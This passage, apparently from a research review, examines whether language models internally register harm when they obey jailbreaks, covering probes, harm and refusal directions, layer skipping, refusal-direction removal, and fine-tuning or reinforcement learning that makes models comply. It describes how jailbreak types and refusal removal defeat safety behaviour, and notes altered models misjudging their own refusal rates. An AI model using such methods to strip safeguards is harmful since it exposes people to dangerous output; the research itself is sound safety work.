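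Patching avoids one weakness of steering because the model produced each copied output on a real prompt. But it doesn't isolate harm, because the copied outputs carry everything that differs between the two prompts. Weng and colleagues also copied them at the last position before the reply, where the model may already represent refusal. In the control experiment, the layers they patched were well past the early ones where attention had its largest advantage in reading harm (layers 10 to 17 in Llama, for instance). The experiment is therefore better evidence that MLPs help produce refusal than that attention recognises harm.

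*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) provides more evidence that later layers can decide whether a model refuses. Li and Harris studied a version of Llama 3 8B that saves computing time by skipping some of its 32 layers for some tokens. At layer 16, a probe on the last input token distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the hidden state at layer 20 was on the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

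They then ran or skipped one later layer while the model processed the prompt. In one case, skipping layer 21 made the model write a fake news report about a government disaster that it otherwise refused to write, although the probe at layer 16 had strongly classed the request as harmful. Skipping a layer turned refusal into compliance for six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned compliance into refusal for one. In another 170 combinations, the model kept refusing.

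A harm signal that an outside classifier can detect at layer 16 doesn't guarantee refusal, but a single later layer rarely decided the outcome. The result may not carry over to ordinary models, because the layer-skipping model's refusals may be easier to disrupt. It gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, compared with 8 per cent for the standard Llama 3.

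Li and Harris also took a request to teach developers how to repair login vulnerabilities and replaced its last hidden state at layer 16 with one from a request to teach attackers how to exploit them. The model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then explained how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same length didn't produce this partial refusal. This single example suggests that the hidden state made the model tend to refuse without changing which task it understood. That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that hidden states at the end of the template group by whether the model refuses.

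### Harm signals during the reply

A model might also register harm only after it has begun to answer. *HARC* therefore computes harmfulness and refusal directions for the reply too, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of harmful replies minus that of harmless replies. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. The researchers removed the models' original refusal direction to obtain harmful replies to requests that the models would otherwise refuse.

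They then measured these signals on successful jailbreak prompts. The table compares the results with those for benign and plain harmful prompts at layer 27 of Llama 3.1.

| Jailbreak type | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rephrasing | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
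| Code-based | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the role-play prompts fit the idea that the model registers the harm in a prompt and then complies. The result for rephrased prompts is puzzling because the model complied despite an active refusal signal. It also conflicts with Weng and colleagues' findings in three models, where automatically rephrased prompts kept more of their harm signal than another type of rewritten prompt did, but the MLPs added little refusal signal. The two studies used different models and measured harm in different places, so whether a model seems to recognise harm in a rephrased prompt may depend on how researchers measure it.

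*HARC* concludes that models recognise harmful content while they write it, even when they missed the harm in the prompt. The measurements do not establish recognition, because the model is also reading the harmful text it has already written, and its hidden states would differ from those on harmless text even if it made no judgement of harm. The researchers also measured the signal for each jailbreak type at the reply token where it peaked, which makes it look stronger than it is over the whole reply.

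The model goes on complying even though the refusal signal is strong during the reply. *HARC* suggests that the signal comes too late to change a reply the model has already committed to. Li and Harris's layer-skipping experiments give this some independent support. When they made the model run all its layers while processing the prompt, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 42 to 10 per cent, compared with a fall to 36 per cent when they did so only during the reply.

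The researchers behind *HARC* then trained models so that both signals would be active on harmful requests. For a harmful prompt, part of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

max(0, m − harm cosine) + max(0, m − refusal cosine),

where the two cosines measure how closely the hidden states at the end of the instruction and the end of the template match the corresponding directions, and m is a minimum that both should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 would give a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive values of either cosine. Matching terms apply to the reply.

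Across four jailbreak methods, average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the role-play and rephrased prompts also moved into the region of plain harmful prompts. These results make it plausible that the missing signals contributed to the jailbreaks' success.

The overall reduction alone can't establish that, because the training also taught the models to write explicit refusals to harmful requests, which could reduce attack success even if the two signals weren't linked. The loss also doesn't directly require one signal to trigger the other, since a model can reduce each term separately. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers the training targeted, so it would be harder to tell in the trained models whether a high harm score reflected recognition of harm or a coming refusal.

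## Evidence from comparing models before and after safety training

*HARC* trained models so that harm and refusal signals would appear together. Other researchers have studied models that lack refusal behaviour. If recognising harm is separate from refusing, a harm signal should already exist in a base model, before any safety training. It should also survive in a chat model whose refusals have been removed by editing its weights or training it to comply. Because these models rarely refuse, a harm signal in them is hard to mistake for a sign that the model is about to refuse.

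A harm signal found in a base model can't be a product of safety training, though it may reflect only the topic of the request. If a harm signal remains after refusal is removed, it must be at least partly distinct from whatever was taken out. Neither finding shows that the model uses the signal.

### Twelve models, with and without refusal

Llorente-Saguer tested one small model (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from each of four families. He compared three versions of each: the base model, the instruction-tuned chat model, and a copy of the chat model that other people had edited to remove its refusal direction.

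He computed a harm direction for each model from 100 harmful prompts (AdvBench) and 100 benign ones (Alpaca), and chose the layer using another 50 of each. He then tested the direction on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. Some of these came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, which he had kept out of the earlier steps.

All twelve models received the bare prompts because base models have no chat template. Max-pooling then combined each prompt's hidden states into one vector by taking the largest value of each entry across all tokens. For example, tokens with hidden states (3, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 2) would give (3, 5).

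He started from the mean difference and then adjusted the direction w to increase

the average of σ(w · (x − y)) over all pairs of a harmful prompt x and a benign prompt y,

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. This is a smooth version of the AUROC. If the harmful prompt is ahead by 2, the pair counts as 0.88 instead of 1, and if it is behind by 2, the pair counts as 0.12 instead of 0. The smoothness lets a computer improve w in small steps.

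Across the twelve models, the adjusted direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7 per cent of harmful prompts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The plain mean difference had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but detected only 70.6 per cent. The table gives the adjusted direction's AUROC for each model, then the share of harmful prompts it detected.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
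|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987, 84% | 0.988, 83% | 0.981, 72% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987, 84% | 0.979, 79% | 0.974, 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980, 82% | 0.988, 86% | 0.991, 89% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970, 71% | 0.981, 77% | 0.980, 74% |

Harm was about as easy to detect in hidden states before safety training as after it. Llorente-Saguer says that the refusal-removed models come within 0.003 AUROC of their instruction-tuned counterparts. This is true only of the average across families, but the gaps for Qwen2.5 (0.007) and Qwen3.5 (0.005) are still small. Qwen2.5's detection rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate drops more, from 83 to 72 per cent, but this limit allows only seven false alarms on 750 benign prompts, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold a long way.

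*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes a similar test on three larger model families. After the researchers removed one refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama. In all three, newly trained probes for moral content were perfectly accurate both before and after the removal. But perfect scores can hide a small loss, and moral content isn't quite the same as harm in a request. The Llama result shows that a model can still refuse some harmful requests after losing its main refusal direction.

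These results make it unlikely that a harm direction represents only refusal, but they don't show that the models recognise harm. In Llorente-Saguer's test, even a random direction had an average AUROC of about 0.64, partly because he reversed any direction that ranked benign prompts above harmful ones. The harmful and benign prompts probably also differ in many ways besides harm. Length could contribute, since the largest value over many tokens tends to be higher than the largest over a few.

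HarmBench prompts were easier to separate from XSTest prompts (0.979) than from Alpaca's everyday instructions (0.961). This is unexpected, because the harmless XSTest prompts contain alarming words that should make them harder to tell from harmful ones. The direction therefore doesn't respond to alarming words alone. It may respond partly to form, because AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest includes many questions.

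### When training turns the direction

Two versions of a model could both encode harm but along different directions. To check this, Llorente-Saguer took the mean-difference direction from each base model and applied it to the chat model trained from that base. The last two columns show the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| Family | Angle between base and chat directions | AUROC of base direction on chat model | Caught with base direction | Caught with chat model's own direction |
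|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In three model families, a direction computed before safety training still worked well afterwards. This suggests that the chat models inherited most of their harm signal from the base models. The result also held for Qwen3.5 models with up to nine billion parameters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly reports that, in four model families, probes trained on base models had about the same AUROC on chat and distilled reasoning models, although the direction turned by up to 35 degrees. Those probes also flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so the signal that transfers may not be purely about harm.

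In Gemma 3, the direction turned by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction missed more than four-fifths of harmful prompts in the chat model. A new direction computed from the chat model still detected harm easily, so training seems to have moved the signal without weakening it. Llorente-Saguer leaves open why this happened only in Gemma.

Removing refusal also rotated the harm direction, by 11 to 42 degrees. In Llama 3.2, it rotated slightly more than it had during instruction tuning. The harm signal still survived the edit, since the chat model's direction worked almost as well on the refusal-removed version as that version's own direction, with a loss of at most 0.003 AUROC.

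### Two directions from the same hidden states

Another of Llorente-Saguer's results makes it hard to speak of "the" toxic concept, even within one model. He gave the four chat models prompts in their usual templates and computed a harm direction in two ways. One used max-pooling over the prompt's tokens. The other used only the last token of the template, which is how researchers usually compute a refusal direction. The two directions were on average 73 degrees apart. (That this matches Gemma's turn during training is a coincidence.)

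Both directions detected harm very well, with an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of hidden state each was computed from. Each also worked on the other kind, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the pooled direction on last-token states and 0.94 for the last-token direction on pooled states.

For example, suppose harm changes the pooled vector by (1, 0.15) and the last token's hidden state by (0.15, 1), so the two differences are 73 degrees apart. If we score last-token states with the pooled direction instead of their own, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks from about 1 to about 0.3. But if the scores within each group vary by much less than 0.3, the groups still separate almost perfectly.

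So two good detectors can point in quite different directions, though they are still related. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, while random directions in spaces of this size typically have cosines of around 0.03.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the hidden states and computed new directions from what was left. The AUROC for detection from the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while detection from pooled states hardly changed. An outside classifier can therefore detect harm without using the direction that researchers usually associate with refusal.

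He also concludes, on weaker evidence, that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. When he removed the pooled direction from pooled states of bare prompts, AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.60. But this direction is the difference between the means of the two fitting groups, and removing it makes their averages equal in every direction, so a large fall was likely however the model stores harm. For example, if harm added 1 to each of three unrelated entries, the mean difference would be (1, 1, 1), and removing that single direction would erase the average difference in all three.

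One of the two main interpretations of the 73-degree gap is that, if Zhao and colleagues are right that refusal forms late in the template, the pooled direction may mostly represent harm and the last-token direction mostly refusal. This fits well with Llorente-Saguer's finding that, when only the last token was read, adding the template raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 69 to 91 per cent. The template adds no information about the request, but it may lead the model to prepare a refusal, which would make harmful prompts easier to spot.

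Alternatively, the model may encode one concept differently at different tokens. Llorente-Saguer says he can't tell from his measurements which explanation is right. Repeating the comparison in the refusal-removed models, which can also use chat templates, would help. If the last-token direction mostly represents refusal, it should detect harm less well in those models.

A toxic-concept vector is specific to a model, layer, token position and pooling method. A jailbreak prompt that scores low on one vector might score high on another from the same model. A vector can also detect harm well without the model using it. This is especially clear with max-pooling, which can combine entries from different tokens into a vector that matches none of the model's hidden states.

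### Models trained to comply

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harm signal remains after training that undoes refusal. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed, even after training on 400 requests.

We would expect this if the models still registered the harm and complied anyway. However, the refusal signal also survived. Zhao and colleagues computed the difference between the hidden states at the end of the template for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted and those for harmless requests. Adding this vector to the hidden states on other harmless requests still made the model refuse many of them, although the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew.

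So fine-tuning may have left both signals in place and changed only how later parts of the model respond to them. Training on a few hundred examples may also leave most directions in a model roughly unchanged, whether or not they relate to safety. Measuring how far an unrelated direction moved, such as one for the language of the prompt, would show how surprising the stable harmfulness score is.

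The surviving refusal signal also casts some doubt on the idea that hidden states at the end of the template mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. The fine-tuned models accepted these requests, but the hidden states still differed from those for harmless requests along a direction that could cause refusal.

### Asking altered models about harm

A more direct approach is to ask an altered model whether a request is harmful. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, did this with altered versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained some to imitate harmful answers (supervised fine-tuning), rewarded others for producing their own harmful answers (reinforcement learning), and removed the refusal direction from the rest. On two prompt collections, all the altered models complied almost completely, scoring about 4.6 to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to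 5. The original Qwen scored 1.0 and 1.6.

For each harmful request, the researchers then asked the model how seriously the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance an answer would contain. The model had to choose from a list of labelled options, and the researchers read its judgement from the probabilities it gave to the labels. This way, an altered model's tendency to ramble or answer the harmful request couldn't spoil the measurement.

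They also tested two ways to bring back refusal. One was to add a reminder to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering. The other was to restore the refusal direction inside the model.

| How the model was altered | Judgement of harmful requests | Effect of the reminder | Effect of restoring the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Close to the original model's | Harmful answers fell close to the original level | Partial recovery |
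| Supervised fine-tuning | Collapsed | Much smaller than after reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| Refusal direction removed | Weaker in Qwen, nearly unchanged in Llama | Differed between Qwen and Llama | Strong recovery |

The models altered by reinforcement learning are the clearest example of models that can recognise harm and still comply. They wrote that a request violated policy and that a safe assistant should refuse it, but answered the same request when a user asked directly. Unlike a probe's output, this judgement is part of the model's own behaviour, so the information about harm must influence what the model writes. The effect of the reminder suggests that this information can still influence refusal too when the prompt draws attention to safety.

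The judgement a model gives when asked about a request doesn't show that it makes the same judgement while answering that request. The question mentions policy and refusal, which may lead the model to assess something it would otherwise ignore.

The collapse after supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because this training damaged much more than safety. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen fell from 68.9 to 24.9 and Llama from 60.3 to 23.6. Llama also fell from 68.3 to zero on a coding test. A model this damaged may fail to answer a question about harm even if its hidden states still contain the information. Kabir and Tiganj trained each model only once, and they caution that they didn't fully match the training settings of the two learning methods, so the damage may come partly from those settings.

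Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness score stayed stable after fine-tuning, while Kabir and Tiganj found that explicit judgements collapsed. The fine-tuning may have damaged the models more in one study than in the other. Or fine-tuning may leave information about harm decodable but stop the model from using it to answer questions. Measuring both the score and the judgements in the same models would help to distinguish these explanations.

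Restoring the refusal direction worked as follows. Let v be the original model's refusal direction with length 1, and let a and b be the positions along v of the altered and original models' hidden states on the same prompt. The new hidden state is

altered hidden state + λ(b − a)v,

where λ sets the strength of the change. If a were 1, b were 6 and λ were 1, the researchers would add 5 along v and leave everything else as it was.

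The strong recovery in models without a refusal direction is consistent with the edit having removed a fairly specific mechanism. It is weaker evidence about whether those models recognise harm, because b comes from the original model, which has already processed the request. Its higher value on a harmful prompt can supply the judgement that the altered model lacks.

A model also doesn't seem to need an accurate picture of its own behaviour to recognise harm in a request. In Kabir and Tiganj's examples, altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, although they almost always complied. Asking a model whether a request is harmful may therefore be more useful than asking whether the model is safe.

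### From altered models to jailbreak prompts

These studies show that a model can stop refusing harmful requests but retain information about harm, though how much of that information it can still use seems to depend on how it was altered. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could therefore monitor requests with a harm direction even after fine-tuning had removed refusals. But the results for Gemma 3 show that the company would have to test the direction after each round of training and perhaps compute a new one.

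These findings don't apply directly to jailbreak prompts. They come from changing a model's weights while keeping the harmful request plain. A jailbreak changes the request instead, which could weaken the harm signal at a stage before refusal. A model that still recognises a plain request for malware as harmful after fine-tuning might not recognise the same request inside a role-play.

None of these comparisons included jailbreak prompts. Llorente-Saguer says he did not test optimised suffixes, conversations that escalate over several turns or changes of language, among other cases, and he thinks his results are most likely to fail on such inputs.

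Refusal-removed models could still help to show whether models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts they obey. Researchers could repeat Zhang and colleagues' control in such a model, comparing harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text. If the model refused neither, an upcoming refusal couldn't explain any difference in their harm scores. If the harmful jailbreak prompts scored close to plain harmful requests and well above the harmless versions, the harm signal would have persisted despite the jailbreak text.

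## Tests of whether the vectors track harm or wording

Using a model that no longer refuses rules out an upcoming refusal as the source of a harm signal, but the signal can still come from how the prompts are written. Researchers usually take harmful and benign prompts from separate collections that differ in phrasing, vocabulary and punctuation, so a vector may distinguish the collections without representing harm.

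The simplest example is the full stop at the end of AdvBench prompts, which Llorente-Saguer had to strip out. With it in place, a classifier that used only the final punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. The same classifier would flag no prompts in his copies of HarmBench and JailbreakBench, where none end in a punctuation mark. The cue may also depend on the copy of AdvBench used, since *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) prints an AdvBench prompt without a full stop.

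Researchers can delete a full stop if they notice it, but other differences between prompt collections are harder to notice. They therefore usually test a vector or probe on collections that were not used to compute it. If it tracks harm, it should still work on them.

### Probes that failed on new collections

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. As probes, they trained support vector machines on the hidden state of each prompt's last token, mainly at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98 per cent when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

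They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Familiar collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
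| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

The probes classed most of the harmful prompts as benign, whereas random guessing would have caught half. One probe missed every prompt in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns and tested this in several ways. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the familiar collections. Using single words and pairs, these classifiers were 84 to 100 per cent accurate, and mostly above 95 per cent. Word counts are therefore enough to tell these collections apart, without a language model's hidden states. This doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary, because requests for malware tend to contain the word "malware", so a word counter and a probe that tracked harm would both do well.

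To separate content from form, Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content in four collections with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewrites. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewrites as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful.

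GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the sentence patterns but keeping the meaning. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The table shows one prompt at each of these steps, with the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B probe on AdvBench prompts of each kind. The first two prompts are Wang and colleagues' example, and the third is a paraphrase invented for illustration.

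| Version | Example | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How to make a bomb | Harmful | 99.5% |
| Harmless rewrite | How to make a bread | Harmless | 20.6% |
| Paraphrased rewrite | What are the steps for baking a loaf? | Harmless | 96.0% |

The second and third prompts ask for the same thing, but a probe with these error rates would probably flag only the second. The full stop can't be the whole explanation. The AdvBench rewrites may have kept it, but the probes did almost as badly on rewrites of HarmBench, whose prompts had no final punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's copy.

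Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless rewrites but not the original harmful prompts. If the probes had still flagged a paraphrased request for a bomb, they would be tracking harm as well as sentence pattern, and if they hadn't, the case that they track only the pattern would be much stronger. Without this test, the probes may also have passed the paraphrased rewrites because GPT-4o's style happened to be closer to that of the benign training prompts.

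Wang and colleagues also tested probes on the harmless part of XSTest, which contains prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these prompts as harmful. They attribute these errors to alarming words in the prompts. But many XSTest prompts are also questions, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would make the same errors.

The failures didn't depend much on how the probes were built. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 23 to 33 per cent of AdvBench prompts at the first layer, 32 to 46 per cent at a middle layer and 34 to 43 per cent at the last. First-layer probes were still 94 to 98 per cent accurate on familiar collections, although the model has done very little processing by then. Base and chat models gave similar results. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the harmless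 rewrites, classifying 23 to 30 per cent correctly.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the concept

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right on 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and on at least 99.8 per cent of those in Alpaca and Dolly. So the models could judge prompts that the probes misclassified. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes are at fault, not the models' understanding.

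A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first for sentence pattern and the second for harm. All the harmful training prompts share a pattern and have the hidden state (3, 1), while the benign ones are at (0, 0). The support vector machine's direction is then (3, 1), which gives the harmful prompts a score of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and the benign ones 0. The threshold lies half-way, at 5. New prompts get these scores:

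| New prompt | Hidden state | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, familiar "harmful" pattern | (3, 0) | 9 | Harmful |
| Harmful, different pattern | (0, 1) | 1 | Harmless |

As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probe flags the harmless rewrite and misses the new harmful prompt, even though the second entry represents harm perfectly. The pattern and harm always occurred together in the training data, so training did not teach the probe to ignore the pattern.

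This also weakens Wang and colleagues' inference that the models' representations depend mainly on structure. They plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using PCA and found that harmful prompts lay close to their harmless rewrites. But PCA shows the directions in which prompts vary most. In the example, the pattern entry varies three times as much as the harm entry, so pattern could dominate a plot even if harm were easy to find along a direction with less variation.

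The toxic-concept vectors in earlier sections have the same weakness. The mean difference between the two training groups is also (3, 1), and the top singular vector lies along the same line. A jailbreak prompt could therefore score low just because its wording differs from that of the harmful prompts used to compute the vector.

### A direction that did transfer

Llorente-Saguer's harm direction, which he computed from AdvBench and Alpaca in small models, did work on new collections. Averaged over twelve models, it separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from benign prompts with AUROCs between 0.961 and 0.979. The lowest figure for any single model was 0.941. His method differed from Wang and colleagues' in several ways:

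| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions (mostly questions) | AdvBench (commands) |
| Benign training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| New harmful prompts | HarmBench, AdvBench | HarmBench, JailbreakBench |
| Benign test prompts | Dolly | Alpaca, XSTest |
| Token position | Last token | Largest value of each entry over all tokens |
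| Layer | Last, with checks at the first and a middle layer | Chosen using separate AdvBench and Alpaca prompts |
| Final punctuation | No removal reported | Removed |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |

The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflicting results, because Wang and colleagues' probes failed at all three depths. Token position alone probably doesn't explain them either. Llorente-Saguer used only the last token of bare prompts in four chat models and still got an average AUROC of 0.972, although this figure includes AdvBench prompts as well as the new collections.

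The form of the training prompts is a more promising explanation. Alpaca consists largely of commands, so Wang and colleagues' probes could learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as benign. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are mostly commands, so such a probe would classify them as benign. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and benign commands, so form was of little use in telling them apart, and his new harmful prompts were also commands.

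Punctuation could add to this effect. If a training question ends in a question mark, the last token's hidden state is that of the question mark. Dropping final punctuation would remove that cue, though the model could still tell a question from a command by its wording. Neither study tested these explanations. Researchers could test them by training Llorente-Saguer's direction on harmful questions, and Wang and colleagues' probes on harmful commands, with and without final punctuation.

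The different measures may also exaggerate the gap between the two results. In the two-entry example, the new harmful prompt scored 1 and an ordinary benign prompt scored 0. Accuracy on such harmful prompts is zero because their score is below the threshold of 5, but the AUROC is 1 because they all score higher than the benign prompts.

But a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. In 9 of Wang and colleagues' 14 combinations of model and training collection, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The Gemma 3 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2 per cent of Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for separating the two collections was at most 0.90.

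### Results between the two

Fomin's results suggest that a probe can rank new prompts fairly well and still misclassify many of them. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails to take control of an AI agent). He trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out.

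On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from familiar datasets and 0.912 when they came from unfamiliar ones. The drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. When HarmBench was held out, the Llama probe classified only 43 per cent of HarmBench prompts correctly from the last token of the user's message, but 65 per cent from the end of the template. The same change in position lowered accuracy on another dataset from 71 to 29 per cent, so no single position was best for every dataset.

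Probes in this experiment can often label a prompt correctly just by identifying its dataset, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the hidden states 89 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 96.6 per cent with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many parts meant to be easier to interpret.

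To see which of these features a malicious-prompt probe could rely on across datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight when he left out dataset i:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) ÷ w.

If a feature had a weight of 2 in the full probe but only 0.4 when one dataset was left out, its retention would be 0.2. Fomin classed 28 to 44 per cent of the most important features as shortcuts of this kind. This doesn't prove that the shortcuts caused the drop in performance, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier experiments found no such causal link.

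To make probes transfer better, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench, which the probe had not seen in training, rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. On Gemma 4 12B, the average AUROC on held-out sources of malicious prompts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. They suggest that, without the instruction, malicious prompts from different sources differed from benign ones along different directions, and that the instruction aligned these directions.

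An instruction to sort messages into classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking almost as much as one that mentioned malice. The improvement therefore doesn't show that models represent harm more consistently when someone asks them about it, so David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness. Mentioning malice could make differences between malicious and benign prompts easier to detect without making the model assess harm.

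More varied training prompts might also help. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) computes a harm direction for each layer from WildGuardMix, which includes harmful and benign prompts in both plain and jailbreak-like forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a harmful prompt's hidden state and this direction stays near zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rises to about 0.4 or more in late layers. For benign prompts, it averages near zero. The paper reports that the pattern holds across paraphrases and in four model families. This addresses part of what Wang and colleagues left out, but the pattern could also hold across paraphrases if the direction tracks topic, which paraphrasing preserves.

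### Benign prompts near the boundary

If a vector tracks dangerous topics rather than harm, testing it on everyday instructions won't reveal this, because few of them mention phishing or identity theft. JailbreakBench includes benign prompts on such topics. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) used these prompts to test a different kind of internal signal.

They applied the logit lens at each token and measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many possible next words. Of the trend measures, monotonicity worked best on Llama and Qwen. It is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction set for that model. For example, if entropy should fall and goes from 5 to 4 to 4.5 to 3, the score is two-thirds. They compared harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with different benign prompts.

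| Model | AUROC with ordinary benign collections | AUROC with JailbreakBench's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On the near-boundary prompts, the score did worse than guessing: it usually ranked a benign prompt as more harmful than a harmful one. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score captures the structure of a prompt rather than whether the request is harmful.

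The two-entry example can produce the same reversal. A harmless prompt at (3, 0) scores 9 and a harmful prompt at (0, 1) scores 1, so the AUROC for separating such prompts would be zero. A score that works well on ordinary benign prompts can therefore still rank harder benign prompts above harmful ones.

However, Nikolenko and colleagues measured entropy trends, not positions along a toxic-concept vector, so their result doesn't show that such vectors would fail in the same way. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled benign asks for "an email that prompts a user for their login credentials", which Nikolenko and colleagues describe as close to phishing in intent, so a high harm score might be correct. Another asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and a high score would be a clearer mistake.

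Llorente-Saguer's direction passed a different test of this kind, separating harmful prompts from XSTest prompts more easily than from Alpaca prompts. But XSTest prompts often use an alarming word in a harmless sense, as in killing a computer process. JailbreakBench's benign prompts can concern the same misuse as its harmful ones, but he tested only the harmful ones. Scoring the benign prompts with the same direction would show whether it can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic.

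A successful probe doesn't show that a model has a concept of harm, even if the probe transfers to new collections. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests about subjects such as weapons and malware, so a direction that detects only those subjects could work on both. A direction that also passed the harder test would be better evidence that harm is decodable.

### Controls for a convincing test

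Neither Wang and colleagues nor Llorente-Saguer tested jailbreak prompts, so their disagreement concerns only plain requests. A convincing test of whether models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts would have to control for both the wording of the request and the jailbreak text around it.

The first control is to compute the vector from harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording. In the two-entry example, subtracting the harmless rewrite (3, 0) from the harmful original (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), which is the harm direction. Wang and colleagues used their harmless rewrites only for testing, but the rewrites could also serve as the benign training prompts. Ball and colleagues built their harmfulness vector from pairs like these. GPT-4o's rewrites might contain awkward phrases such as "make a bread", and the vector could then separate natural sentences from odd ones. Having GPT-4o rewrite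 both prompts in each pair would reduce that risk.

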